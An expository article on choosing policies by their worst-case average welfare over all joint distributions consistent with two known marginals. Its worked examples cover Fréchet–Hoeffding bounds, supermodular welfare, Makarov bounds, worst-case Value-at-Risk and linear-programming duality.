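# Worst-case evaluation of policies when two distributions are known but their joint distribution is not

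## Marginals, couplings and the worst-case criterion

Worst-case evaluation over couplings is a method for choosing among policies when the decision-maker knows the distribution of each of two quantities in a population but not their joint distribution. For example, a government may know how many of its citizens are poor and how many are ill, but not how many are both. The method scores each policy by the lowest average welfare it could produce under any joint distribution consistent with the two known distributions, and selects the policy with the highest score. Economists have used it to study taxes, quotas and the pricing of several goods at once. The mathematics comes from probability theory, and the decision rule comes from statistics and the theory of choice under uncertainty.

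### Two marginals, many joint distributions

Suppose that 40% of a population is poor and 30% is ill. Each figure describes the distribution of one variable alone, called a *marginal distribution*, or marginal, because its values appear in the margins of a two-way table. The *joint distribution* gives the share of people in each combination of income and health, and these shares fill the body of the table. Here the body has four cells, and given the marginals, the share t of people who are both poor and ill determines all four.

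| | Ill | Well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | t | 0.4 − t | 0.4 |
| Not poor | 0.3 − t | 0.3 + t | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |

No share can be negative, so t lies between 0 and 0.3, and any value in that range produces a table with the right totals. Each such table is a *coupling* of the two marginals, meaning a joint distribution with those marginals, and the set of all couplings is the *coupling set*. At t = 0.3 every ill person is poor, and at t = 0 no ill person is. At t = 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 illness is equally common among the poor and everyone else, which is the *independent coupling*. The two totals give no reason to prefer independence to any other value of t, though people often assume it when they lack data.

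The same reasoning works for any two events. If they have probabilities p and q, their overlap t satisfies

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ t ≤ min(p, q).

The overlap t cannot exceed the smaller of p and q, which gives the right-hand side. The left-hand side holds because p + q − t, the share of people to whom at least one event applies, cannot exceed 1. These limits can be very loose. In survey data on household finance from *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026), the shares of people with credit-card debt and with car loans allow an overlap from 0 to 40.6%. The actual overlap is 28.0%, which cannot be determined from the two shares alone.

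Income in dollars takes many values, not two, and the definitions carry over. Let F(x) be the share of people whose first variable is at most x, G(y) the share whose second variable is at most y, and H(x, y) the share for whom both hold. Applying the inequality above to the events "at most x" and "at most y" gives

max{F(x) + G(y) − 1, 0} ≤ H(x, y) ≤ min{F(x), G(y)}.

These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, which every coupling obeys at every x and y. Dall'Aglio and Bona (2011) write the set of couplings as Γ(F; G) and call it the Fréchet class, its other common name. Both bounds are couplings, and Cuadras (2006), in *The importance of being the upper bound in the bivariate family*, gives their form for continuous variables. At the upper bound, F(X) = G(Y), so each person holds the same rank in both distributions. This is the *comonotone coupling*. At the lower bound, F(X) = 1 − G(Y), so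 the highest rank in one distribution goes with the lowest in the other. This is the *countermonotone coupling*. If "poor" and "ill" are coded as 1 and their opposites as 0, the running example is comonotone at t = 0.3 and countermonotone at t = 0. With three or more variables, the lower bound is generally not a distribution.

### Why the joint distribution is often missing

People commonly know both totals in a table but not the cell where they cross, often because of how they collect data. The CDC, the US public-health agency, faced a problem very close to counting people who are both poor and ill when it combined the March 1996 Current Population Survey, which has family income, with the 1995 National Health Interview Survey, which has doctor visits. Its staff used statistical matching, pairing a record in one file with a similar record in the other and treating the two people as one.

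Most countries survey different households about income, consumption and wealth, because many households would refuse a questionnaire long enough to cover all three. The surveys therefore don't show the joint distribution, which an expert group of Eurostat and the OECD has tried to estimate. According to the OECD's *Measuring the joint distribution of household income, consumption and wealth*, the group found the three partially correlated, more strongly in the tails of the joint distribution than around its middle. Neither assuming independence nor pairing by rank would have described those households well.

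Econometricians call this the problem of data combination. In *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), one sample identifies the joint distribution of y and x, another identifies that of x and w, and the researcher wants to learn about the joint distribution of y, x and w, which neither sample identifies. For example, a regression's outcome and a suspected confounder may be in separate files whose records cannot be matched. For that case, *Partially Linear Models under Data Combination* (2022) gives bounds on the effect of interest instead of a single estimate that relies on a strong assumption.

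The joint distribution can also be unknown in markets. A regulator can estimate from purchases how much people want a good, but purchases don't show how much one person's consumption harms or benefits others. Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, uses vaccination as an example. Officials may know how willingness to pay for a vaccine varies, and what a vaccination is worth to society on average, without knowing whether the people who most want it are the ones who would otherwise spread the disease. They might be cautious people who already avoid crowds. Some researchers have measured this relationship for particular goods, but they needed detailed individual data on both consumption and social cost, which Kang points out are missing in many policy settings. Kang's regulator knows less than two marginals, because she has the whole distribution of consumption preferences but only the mean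 of the external benefit.

A randomised drug trial estimates the distribution of outcomes among treated patients and among untreated ones, which are the two marginals. It cannot determine their coupling, because nobody can observe the same patient at the same moment with and without the drug. A larger trial estimates the marginals more precisely but still does not determine the coupling.

### The criterion

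Let a stand for a *policy*, which may be an action, a rule, a price schedule or anything else the decision-maker can choose. Let w(a, x, y) be the welfare that results when policy a meets a person with characteristics x and y, and let Π be the coupling set. The *worst-case value* of the policy is

V(a) = inf over π in Π of E_π[w(a, X, Y)],

where E_π is the average over the population if π is the true coupling. The infimum is the greatest lower bound. It stands in for the minimum because some problems have couplings that come ever closer to the lowest value without reaching it. The *maxmin rule* says to choose the policy with the highest V(a), so the whole problem is to find

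sup over a of inf over π in Π of E_π[w(a, X, Y)].

Carroll (2017), in *Robustness and Separation in Multidimensional Screening*, applies the same formula to a seller's pricing scheme, with the buyer's expected payment in place of welfare. Statisticians tend to count losses instead of gains, so they write the criterion as a minimax rule, in which they minimise the largest expected loss.

A decision-maker who follows this rule assumes the worst only about how the two variables pair up. She still averages over people in the usual way, using the shares she knows, so she does not assume that everyone is ill or that every patient reacts badly.

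Policy A reaches only the poor and yields 10 units of welfare for each ill person it reaches, so its average welfare is 10t. Policy B yields 3 units per ill person regardless of income, so its average is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. Policy C reaches only the non-poor and yields 10 units per ill person, so its average is 10 × (0.3 − t) = 3 − 10t.

| Policy | Welfare at overlap t | Worst-case value | Under independence (t = 0.12) | Best case |
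|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10t | 0 | 1.2 | 3 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| C | 3 − 10t | 0 | 1.8 | 3 |

Policy A has no effect if no poor person is ill, and policy C has no effect if every ill person is poor. Both cases are consistent with the known figures, so B is the maxmin choice among these three policies.

An analyst who assumed independence would pick C, which earns 1.8, over A, which earns 1.2, and B, which earns less than either. B is not the best of the three at any value of t, because A beats it when t is above 0.09 and C beats it when t is below 0.21. The welfare of A and the welfare of C always add up to 3, so one of them earns at least 1.5. The only reason to choose B is that the decision-maker does not know t and is unwilling to put probabilities on it. The example helps show how much welfare that attitude can sacrifice, though whether the attitude is sensible is a separate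 question from how the rule works.

Further information shrinks the coupling set, and even a little can change the recommendation. Suppose that both surveys also record age and that half the population is old. Among the old, 70% are poor and 50% are ill, while among the young, 10% are poor and 10% are ill. The overall totals are still 40% and 30%. The overlap must now be between 0.7 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.2 and 0.5 among the old, and between 0 and 0.1 among the young. Averaging the two halves puts t between 0.1 and 0.3. The worst-case value of A rises from 0 to 1.0, which exceeds B's 0.9, so the maxmin rule switches to A.

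Statistical matching normally assumes that income and health are independent within each age group. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* notes that the two separate files cannot test this assumption. It gives t = 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.18, at which A yields 1.8 and C yields 1.2. Plain independence gave 1.2 for A and 1.8 for C, so choosing between two seemingly harmless defaults reverses the ranking of the policies.

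Researchers in finance and insurance have argued most strongly that extra information is needed. Bartl, Kupper and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal and Dependence Uncertainty*, say the main pitfall of relying on marginals alone is that the resulting bounds are too wide to be informative. For options on several assets, the bounds may be no better than those implied by the absence of arbitrage. They also doubt that anyone knows the marginals perfectly, so they let the marginals vary too, which further enlarges the set of possible joint distributions. Partial records of the joint distribution can narrow the bounds. *Sharp Fréchet–Hoeffding Bounds under Selectively Incomplete Observation* (2026) establishes the tightest bounds available from known marginals plus incomplete records. Its illustrations, on intergenerational mobility, treatment outcomes and split questionnaires, show that such records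 can narrow the range substantially even when none of them contains both variables. Logical constraints also remove some of the uncertainty, and Conti, Marella and Scanu study how much in *Uncertainty Analysis in Statistical Matching*. For instance, a rule that no child holds a mortgage sets one cell of the joint table to zero before any records are matched.

### When the coupling makes no difference

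For some policies none of this matters. Suppose that welfare splits into one part that depends only on x and another that depends only on y, so that w = f(x) + g(y). Then under every coupling

E[f(X) + g(Y)] = E[f(X)] + E[g(Y)],

and each term on the right depends on one marginal only. The worst case, the best case and the independent case all coincide. A cash grant worth 2 to each poor person, together with a clinic worth 3 to each ill person, yields 2 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.7 whatever t may be.

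In the two-by-two table, let P equal 1 for a poor person and 0 otherwise, and let I equal 1 for an ill person and 0 otherwise. Any welfare function on the four cells has the form k + bP + cI + dPI, with constants k, b, c and d. Its average is k + 0.4b + 0.3c + dt, where t is the share of people who are both poor and ill. The average depends on t only through d, the extra welfare from being both poor and ill beyond the sum of the separate effects. Policy A has d = 10, policy B has d = 0, and policy C, whose welfare is 10I − 10PI, has d = −10. The worst-case criterion therefore matters only when the effect of one variable on welfare depends on the value of the other.

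Kang's regulation problem can be split in the same way. What consumers gain from a good, less the cost of producing it, depends only on their preferences, so the demand distribution determines its average. The external benefit is each person's external benefit per unit multiplied by the quantity that person consumes, so its average depends on the unknown coupling.

A policy with additive welfare has a guaranteed value, which is attractive under the maxmin rule, but another policy can still be better. Once the age figures are known, A beats B at every remaining value of t, even though A's welfare varies with the coupling and B's does not. Carroll makes a similar point about a seller who prices each good separately. The seller's expected revenue depends only on the marginals, but this does not prove that separate prices are best, because a bundled offer might earn an amount that varies with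 the coupling and is always higher.

### Origins

The study of distributions with given marginals grew out of Italian statistics. Corrado Gini disliked the correlation coefficient because its possible range changes with the marginals, and in the 1930s his school looked for the pairing of two sequences that gives the strongest association. Giorgio Dall'Aglio, who joined the Rome group in 1956, tells this history in an interview with Durante, Puccetti and colleagues (2016), *Distributions with given marginals*. Wassily Hoeffding had worked out much of the theory in 1940, but he published it in an obscure German journal and it was overlooked because of the war. He proved that the covariance of two variables equals the integral of H(x, y) − F(x)G(y) over all x and y, so the correlation is lowest when H is at its lower bound and highest when H is at its upper bound. Maurice Fréchet published the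 inequality for H in 1951, and his paper drew others to the subject. One of them was Abe Sklar, who in 1959 introduced copulas, the functions that join marginals into a joint distribution.

Leonid Kantorovich had meanwhile posed the problem of moving one distribution of mass onto another at the lowest cost. Rüschendorf (2025), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Fréchet functionals and mass transportation*, stresses that this is the same problem as optimizing an expected value over couplings. Kantorovich's admissible transport plans are exactly the couplings of the two distributions, and the optimal plan is the coupling with the lowest expected cost. Researchers in the two fields were often unaware of each other's work.

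Grünwald and Halpern (2008), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*, trace the worst-case criterion to Abraham Wald's 1950 work on statistical decisions and to Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, who in 1989 gave axioms for an agent who holds a set of prior distributions and judges each act by its lowest expected utility. A standard objection is that nobody can say where the boundary of such a set should lie. Grünwald and Halpern answer that in some problems the boundary is natural. Coupling sets are a good candidate, since the marginals determine exactly which joint distributions belong, provided one trusts the marginals.

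Carroll's 2017 paper applies the worst-case rule to a coupling set. A principal, such as a seller, sets terms for a buyer who has several pieces of private information. The principal has "non-Bayesian uncertainty about the correlation structure", meaning that she puts no probabilities on the couplings. She knows the distribution of the buyer's value for each good and judges each selling scheme by its lowest expected profit over all possible couplings of those values.

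## The worst coupling for a given policy

To apply the maxmin rule, a decision-maker needs the worst-case value of each policy she is considering, which she can compute one policy at a time. For a fixed policy, welfare is a function w(x, y) of the two characteristics, and the worst case is the coupling that minimizes average welfare.

In the table of poverty and illness, the worst coupling depended on the sign of d, the extra welfare from being both poor and ill. It was the countermonotone coupling for policy A and the comonotone one for policy C. When the variables take many values, there is an interaction like d for every pair of values of x and every pair of values of y. If all the interactions have the same sign, the worst coupling is again one of these two extremes, but if the signs are mixed, it can be very different from both.

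### Supermodular and submodular welfare

Welfare is *supermodular* if a rise in y is worth at least as much to a person with a high x as to a person with a low x. It is *submodular* if a rise in y is worth at most as much to the person with the high x. In symbols, w is supermodular if, for all x < x′ and y < y′,

w(x, y) + w(x′, y′) ≥ w(x, y′) + w(x′, y),

and submodular if the inequality runs the other way. If the two sides are always equal, then w has the additive form f(x) + g(y), and the coupling makes no difference.

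Suppose a sick-pay scheme yields xy units of welfare for a person with x dependants who is ill for y weeks. An extra week of cover is worth 3 units to someone with three dependants and 1 unit to someone with one, so this welfare function is supermodular. Now suppose people live on wages x and savings y, and welfare is the square root of x + y. Extra savings matter less to someone with high wages, so this function is submodular. More generally, a convex function of x + y is supermodular and a concave one is submodular.

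A smooth function w is supermodular if its mixed second derivative ∂²w/∂x∂y is never negative, which *Robust risk management via multi-marginal optimal transport* (Ennaji, Mérigot and colleagues, 2022) uses as its definition. Functions with kinks can also be supermodular, such as the smaller of x and y, which applies when two inputs are useful only together. The larger of x and y is submodular.

### Swapping two pairs

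The worst coupling for supermodular welfare is the countermonotone one, which can be proved for a finite population by swapping y values. Suppose n people each have a value of x and a value of y, and one of them has both a higher x and a higher y than another. Before these two swap their y values, they together contribute w(x, y) + w(x′, y′) to welfare. Afterwards they contribute w(x, y′) + w(x′, y), which is no larger by the four-point inequality. The swap affects nobody else, and it leaves both marginals unchanged because the population still contains the same values of x and y.

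Suppose everyone is lined up in order of x. If the y values are not in decreasing order, someone stands next to a neighbour with a higher x and a higher y. Swapping their y values removes one pair of people whose x and y are in the same order, so repeated swaps must eventually stop. They stop only when the highest x has the lowest y, the second highest x has the second lowest y, and so on. No swap raises total welfare, and the starting arrangement was arbitrary, so no arrangement has lower total welfare than the countermonotone one.

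If three people under the sick-pay scheme have 1, 2 and 3 dependants and are ill for 1, 2 and 3 weeks respectively, total welfare is 1 + 4 + 9 = 14.

| Weeks of illness for the people with 1, 2 and 3 dependants | Total welfare |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 14 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 13 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 11 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 10 |

If w is submodular, each of these swaps raises total welfare or leaves it unchanged. The reverse swaps therefore never raise it, and they lead to the comonotone coupling, which is the worst case.

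Puccetti and Wang (2015), in *Extremal Dependence Concepts*, trace this argument to the 1934 book *Inequalities* by Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya, who showed that the sum of products of two lists of numbers is largest when both lists are in the same order. Lorentz extended the result to all supermodular functions in 1953. The result also holds for continuous distributions because a large enough finite arrangement can approximate any coupling arbitrarily closely.

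To write down the answer for general marginals, let F⁻¹(u) be the value of x at rank u, so that F⁻¹(0.5) is the median, and define G⁻¹ in the same way. Let U be a person's rank in the distribution of x, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then the worst-case value is

E w(F⁻¹(U), G⁻¹(1 − U)) if w is supermodular,

E w(F⁻¹(U), G⁻¹(U)) if w is submodular.

Each worst-case value is a single average over ranks, so the decision-maker does not have to search through infinitely many joint distributions. For example, let x and y both be uniform on [0, 1], with w = xy. The worst-case value is the average of u(1 − u), which is 1/6. Independence gives 1/4, and the comonotone coupling gives 1/3.

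### Why the extremes are extreme

Cambanis, Simons and Stout (1976), in *Inequalities for Ek(X, Y) when the Marginals are Fixed*, proved a stronger result by a different route. Suppose for simplicity that x and y have largest possible values x̄ and ȳ and that w is smooth. Then

E w(X, Y) = E w(X, ȳ) + E w(x̄, Y) − w(x̄, ȳ) + ∫∫ w_xy(s, t) H(s, t) ds dt,

where w_xy is the mixed second derivative and H(s, t) is the share of people with X at most s and Y at most t. The first three terms depend only on the marginals. The coupling enters only through H, and if w is supermodular, every value of H has a weight that is zero or positive. Raising H anywhere therefore cannot lower average welfare. Hoeffding's formula for the covariance is the special case w = xy, where all the weights equal 1. Cambanis and colleagues replaced the derivative with a measure, which lets the proof cover functions with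 kinks.

The countermonotone and comonotone couplings are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds on H, so they give the lowest and highest average welfare. The theorem also ranks many couplings in between. Tchen (1980), in *Inequalities for Distributions with Given Marginals*, independently proved a version of it and showed that the usual correlation coefficient and two rank correlations, Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho, also rise with H. If a decision-maker is sure that H is nowhere below some particular joint distribution, then that distribution is her worst case for supermodular welfare. For instance, if she can rule out a negative relationship, in the sense that H is nowhere below the product of the marginals, her worst case is independence.

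Every value between the two extremes is also possible, because any mixture of two couplings is a coupling. A decision-maker who knows only the marginals can therefore report the exact range of average welfare.

The theorems need some technical conditions. Cambanis and colleagues required certain averages to be finite, and said that they could neither prove nor disprove the result without such conditions. According to *On convex order and supermodular order without finite mean* (2025), later references often cite Tchen's proof but leave out his requirements on the function. The omission is harmless when the variables are bounded and the welfare function is well-behaved, but it could matter for very heavy-tailed losses, whose average may be infinite.

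Puccetti and Wang explain that with three or more variables, the comonotone coupling still gives the highest average of any supermodular function, so it is still the worst case for submodular welfare. But there is generally no single coupling that minimises all supermodular functions, because three variables cannot all be in opposite order to one another. Ennaji and colleagues describe an exception, where the signs of the interactions allow the variables to be split into two groups, with positive interactions within each group and negative ones between them. Reversing the scale of one group then makes the whole function supermodular, so the extreme coupling moves the variables within each group together and the two groups in opposite directions.

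The same structure has been useful in voting theory. Munagala, Ye and Zhang (2026), in *Deliberation via Matching*, study a protocol in which voters who disagree about two candidates discuss them in pairs. They measure how large the ratio of the winner's total distance from the voters to the best candidate's can be when the distances are unknown. This problem is hard to solve directly, but the objective is supermodular in the distances, so they could take the voters to be in sorted order in the worst case. They used this to prove that the ratio is at most three.

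### Two safeguards

Suppose that a chemical plant has two safeguards, each of which fails in 1% of emergencies, and that an accident happens only if both fail. The Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds put the share of emergencies that end in an accident between

max(0.01 + 0.01 − 1, 0) = 0 and min(0.01, 0.01) = 0.01.

Under independence the share is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. In the worst case the two safeguards always fail together, so the share is a hundred times as large and the second safeguard adds nothing. A third with the same failure rate would add nothing in the worst case either. *The upper copula capacity* (Côté and Wang, 2026) shows that the largest probability that several events all happen is the probability of the least likely one.

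To guard against the worst case, the plant should therefore prefer a single safeguard that fails 0.5% of the time to two that each fail 1% of the time, since those two could always fail together. If the two fail independently, however, both fail only 0.01% of the time, one fiftieth of the single safeguard's rate. Real safeguards probably lie between these cases, but even slight dependence can raise the joint failure rate far above the independent figure. If one emergency in a thousand has a common cause, such as a power cut, that disables both safeguards, and they otherwise fail independently, both fail about 0.11% of the time, eleven times the rate under independence.

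If one failure is enough to cause an accident, the worst coupling is reversed. The share of emergencies with at least one failure is 0.02 − t, where t is the share with both, so it is largest when the failures never coincide. The worst case is then barely worse than independence, with a share of 0.02 instead of 0.0199. Statisticians use this calculation when they run several tests at once. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, and Côté and Wang note that the largest possible chance of a false alarm is then exactly the permitted rate.

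Knowing H at one point tightens the bounds at nearby points. Suppose that 25% of people are below the median in both income and health. From the marginals alone, the share of people in the bottom 60% of both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. The known point narrows this range to 25% to 45%, because moving each cut-off from 50% to 60% adds between zero and ten percentage points. Bartl and colleagues give an example, with only two variables and exactly known marginals, in which no coupling comes close to the improved bound.

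### When neither extreme is the worst

Many policies succeed or fail depending on whether a total crosses a threshold. Suppose two rivers feed a reservoir, and their contributions to its level, X and Y, are each uniform between 0 and 1 metre. The dam overflows if X + Y is at least 1.5 metres. A planner who knows only these two distributions wants to know the largest possible probability of an overflow.

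The overflow indicator, which is 1 if the dam overflows and 0 otherwise, is neither supermodular nor submodular. If each river can rise from 0.4 to 0.8, the dam overflows only when both do, so the interaction is positive. If each can rise from 0.5 to 1, one river rising is enough, so the interaction is negative. The swapping argument therefore fails, and the couplings give the following results.

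| Coupling | Probability that X + Y ≥ 1.5 |
|---|---|
| Countermonotone | 0 |
| Independent | 0.125 |
| Comonotone | 0.25 |
| Worst | 0.5 |

Under the countermonotone coupling, the total is always 1, so there is never an overflow. Under independence, the overflow region is a triangle with two sides of length 0.5, so the probability of overflow is 0.125. Under the comonotone coupling, an overflow requires both rivers to be above 0.75, which happens with probability 0.25.

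No coupling can make the probability of overflow exceed 0.5. For any x and y that add up to 1.5, there is no overflow when X < x and Y < y, so an overflow requires X ≥ x or Y ≥ y. The probability of overflow is therefore at most P(X ≥ x) + P(Y ≥ y). Taking x = y = 0.75 gives a bound of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

The coupling that reaches 0.5 pairs the upper halves of the two distributions in opposite order. Whenever X is at least 0.5, Y equals 1.5 − X, which is also uniform between 0.5 and 1. The total is then exactly 1.5, so the dam overflows half of the time. The lower halves can be paired in any way. This coupling is so damaging because no overflow has a larger total than it needs. Under the comonotone coupling, two rivers at 0.95 make a total of 1.9, far more than an overflow needs, while two rivers at 0.7 fall just short.

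The general version of this argument is the *Makarov bound*:

largest P(X + Y ≥ z) = the smallest value of P(X ≥ x) + P(Y ≥ y) over all x + y = z,

or 1 if that value is greater than 1. The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov posed the problem of bounding the distribution of a sum from its marginals, and Makarov and Rüschendorf solved it independently in 1982. Zhang and Richardson (2024), in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables*, set out the coupling that attains the bound. If t is the smallest possible probability that the total stays below z, it pairs the lowest share t of each distribution rank by rank and the rest in opposite order. In the reservoir example t is 0.5. The same bounds apply to a difference of two variables, and so to the gap between a patient's outcomes with and without a treatment.

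Zhang and Richardson also correct some confusion about whether the bounds can be reached exactly. With the two uniform variables above, consider a policy that pays 1 unit whenever X + Y is at most 1. Its worst-case value is 0, but no coupling produces 0. X + Y averages 1 under every coupling, so it cannot exceed 1 for everybody. It can exceed 1 by a tiny amount for nearly everybody, however, which brings the average payment as close to 0 as one likes. Zhang and Richardson show that some coupling does reach the bound exactly if at least one of the variables is discrete.

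The worst coupling also changes with the threshold. If the dam overflows at 1.2 metres, the worst coupling pairs the top 80% of each distribution so that every pair adds up to 1.2. Working out the worst case separately for each threshold and adding up the results therefore overstates the worst-case average. The average of X + Y is the area under the curve P(X + Y ≥ z) between z = 0 and z = 2. The worst-case probability is 1 up to z = 1 and 2 − z from there on, so the area under the worst-case curve is 1.5. But the average of X + Y is 1 under every coupling. Côté and Wang prove that, for a broad class of functions, adding up the separate worst cases gives the true worst case only if a single coupling is the worst one at every threshold.

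Even without thresholds, the worst coupling can be neither comonotone nor countermonotone. Cambanis and colleagues consider (x − ½)²(y − ½)², again with uniform variables, which is large for people who are far from the middle in both respects. Its average is 1/80 under both the comonotone and the countermonotone coupling and 1/144 under independence, so independence is worse than either extreme. Another coupling is worse still. The function is a product of two squared distances from the middle, and a product is supermodular, so the worst coupling pairs the distances in opposite order. People in the middle of one distribution are matched with people at either end of the other, and the average falls to 1/480. Sorting therefore finds the worst coupling here once each variable is replaced by its distance from the middle. Many welfare functions have no such rescaling, and the decision-maker then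 has to find the worst coupling by computation.

### Worst-case Value-at-Risk

Banks and insurers were among the earliest heavy users of these bounds, because they often know the distribution of losses on each business line much better than they know the dependence between the losses, a problem they call *dependence uncertainty*. A standard measure of a firm's risk is *Value-at-Risk*, or VaR. The 99% VaR is the smallest amount that the loss exceeds with a probability of at most 1%. Regulators use measures of this kind to decide how much capital a firm must hold. The *worst-case Value-at-Risk* of a total loss is the highest VaR that any coupling of the individual losses can produce or come arbitrarily close to. For two losses, the Makarov bound gives the largest possible probability that the total exceeds a given threshold, and the worst-case 99% VaR is the threshold at which that probability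 equals 1%.

Take two losses, in millions of dollars, each of which exceeds x with probability 1/(1 + x)². Each has a 99% VaR of 9.

| Coupling | 99% VaR of the total |
|---|---|
| Countermonotone | 13.1 |
| Independent | 14.1 |
| Comonotone | 18.0 |
| Worst | 26.3 |

By this measure, the worst case is almost half as large again as the comonotone one, although people often assume that risks are most dangerous when they move perfectly together. The worst coupling pairs the top 1% of one loss with the top 1% of the other in opposite order. Within that 1% of cases, the total is lowest when both losses are at their 99.5th percentile of 13.1, so it is always at least 26.3.

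Another common measure, Tail Value-at-Risk (TVaR), is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. The comonotone coupling does give the highest TVaR for the total. Each loss here has a TVaR of 19, so the worst-case TVaR of the total is 38. De Vecchi, Nendel and Vanduffel (2026), in *Hidden Dependence and Aggregate Tail Risk*, note that the worst-case VaR is at least the sum of the individual VaRs (18 in this example) and may approach the sum of the individual TVaRs. It gets close to the latter when the worst coupling can keep the total nearly constant throughout the tail.

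The Makarov formula extends to larger portfolios as an upper limit, but *Model-free bounds on Value-at-Risk using extreme value information and statistical distances* (2016) notes that with more than two risks the limit may not be attainable. Suppose three rivers feed the reservoir, each uniform between 0 and 1, and it overflows when their total reaches 2.5. The formula limits the overflow probability to 0.5, but an exact result of Côté and Wang gives a maximum of 1/3. Each river's shortfall is the amount by which it falls below 1, and in an overflow the three shortfalls add up to at most 0.5. If overflows have probability p, each shortfall averages at least p/2 during them, since the smallest values available are those between 0 and p. So 3p/2 is at most 0.5, and p is at most 1/3.

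*A duality approach to the worst case value at risk* (2009) adds the covariance of two losses to the marginals and finds that the worst-case VaR generally falls. De Vecchi and colleagues start from a reference model of the joint distribution, such as the Gaussian one that many firms use, and allow only small departures from it that keep the marginals fixed. But however small the allowed departure, there is a confidence level beyond which the worst case is exactly as bad as if the firm knew nothing about the dependence. The two findings are compatible because the second is about extreme confidence levels and allows for some error in the firm's model.

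Suppose, for example, that a bank has made 100 loans of $1 million, each with a 1% chance of default and a total loss on default. If defaults are independent, the 99.99% VaR is $6 million. Now suppose there is also a 0.02% chance of a crash in which every borrower defaults, and the default rate at other times is slightly lower, so that each loan's overall chance of default is still 1%. The correlation between any two defaults rises from zero to only about 2%, which would be very hard to detect, but the 99.99% VaR rises to $100 million. De Vecchi and colleagues call this *hidden dependence*, because the reference model describes the data well except when losses are extreme.

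De Vecchi and colleagues concede that the extreme couplings may seem unrealistic, but they answer that firms have too little data on simultaneous large losses to rule them out, and that extreme losses have sometimes occurred together. Even a bank that finds the worst-case VaR too far-fetched for setting capital requirements can use it to see how much of its reported figure comes from the assumed dependence. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, encourages banks to provide such uncertainty bounds.

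## Choosing the best policy: linear programming and the game against nature

Sorting and threshold formulas give the worst coupling only for certain shapes of welfare function. If x and y take finitely many values, we can find it for any welfare function by solving a *linear programme*, which minimises or maximises a linear expression subject to linear constraints. A second linear programme, only slightly larger, finds the best policy.

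### The worst coupling as a linear programme

Suppose that x takes m values, with population shares p₁ to p_m, and y takes n values, with shares q₁ to q_n. A coupling is then a table of mn cells, in which π_ij is the share of people with the i-th value of x and the j-th value of y. If a policy yields welfare w_ij for these people, its worst-case value is the answer to

minimise Σ_ij w_ij π_ij

subject to Σ_j π_ij = p_i for every i, Σ_i π_ij = q_j for every j, and π_ij ≥ 0.

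This is Kantorovich's transport problem with welfare in place of cost, and standard software easily solves it for tables with thousands of cells. The analyst can include continuous variables by cutting their ranges into slices. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) first finds the lowest and highest output that a model can produce within each cell, then spreads probability over the cells in the most and least favourable ways that preserve each slice's total probability. Because the first step allows for anything that could happen inside a cell, coarse slices widen the bounds without making them wrong.

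*Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) notes that a linear programme over a bounded set always has a solution at a corner of that set, so the search only needs to check the corners of the coupling set. These corners are tables with many empty cells. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) shows that some worst coupling in an m-by-n table has at most m + n − 1 positive cells. In a ten-by-ten table, at most 19 of the 100 cells need to be positive.

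To see why, we can start with four positive cells at the corners of a rectangle. Moving a small share ε of the population out of the top-left and bottom-right cells and into the other two keeps every row and column total the same and changes average welfare by ε times a constant. At least one direction, this one or its reverse, therefore does not raise welfare, and we can keep moving people that way until one of the four cells is empty. The same argument works for any closed loop of positive cells that alternates between steps along a row and steps along a column, so repeating it removes every loop. If we then draw the m rows and n columns as points, and each remaining positive cell as a line joining its row to its column, the drawing has no loops and therefore has at most m + n − 1 lines.

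In the two-by-two table of poverty and illness, the limit is three positive cells out of four, which is why the worst cases were t = 0 for policy A and t = 0.3 for policy C. In larger tables, the limit means that most values of x go with only one or two values of y. Real populations rarely look like that, which is a fair criticism of worst-case evaluation.

Independence is at the other extreme. It puts people in every cell, so we can move people around any rectangle in either direction. By the rectangle argument, it can be a worst coupling for a single policy only if no such move changes welfare. Welfare is then additive, and every coupling gives the same welfare.

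### A lower bound that the marginals fix

Suppose a grant worth 1 unit goes to every household whose number of dependants plus weeks of illness is at least 4. A third of households have one dependant, a third have two and a third have three, and weeks of illness have the same distribution.

| | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dependant | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 dependants | 0 | 1 | 1 |
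| 3 dependants | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every household gets the grant under the countermonotone coupling, and two thirds do under both the comonotone and the independent coupling. The worst coupling pairs one dependant with two weeks, two dependants with one week, and three dependants with three weeks, so only a third of households get the grant.

No coupling is worse than the one just described. Households with three dependants always get the grant, and the others contribute at least zero, so the average is at least 1 × ⅓ = ⅓ under any coupling, and this one gives exactly ⅓.

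The general version of this argument gives each value of x a number α_i and each value of y a number β_j, chosen so that α_i + β_j is never above w_ij. The sum α_i + β_j is then an additive lower bound on welfare, and the marginals alone determine its average. For every coupling,

Σ_ij w_ij π_ij ≥ Σ_ij (α_i + β_j) π_ij = Σ_i p_i α_i + Σ_j q_j β_j.

Finding the best bound of this kind is another linear programme, called the *dual*:

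maximise Σ_i p_i α_i + Σ_j q_j β_j subject to α_i + β_j ≤ w_ij for every i and j.

The best bound equals the worst-case value, by the duality theorem of linear programming. In the grant example, the best bound has α = 1 for three dependants and zeros everywhere else. A reader can therefore check a reported worst-case value with simple arithmetic, using a coupling that attains it and a list of α's and β's that proves welfare can fall no lower. The bound must also equal welfare wherever the worst coupling puts people, because any slack there would put the best bound below the worst-case value.

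The worst coupling need not be unique. *Quantitative Stability in Discrete Optimal Transport* (2025) describes when it is. Uniqueness fails when welfare is constant along an edge or face of the coupling set. These ties become essential when we also choose the policy, because good policies are often designed to create them.

### One programme for the policy and its guarantee

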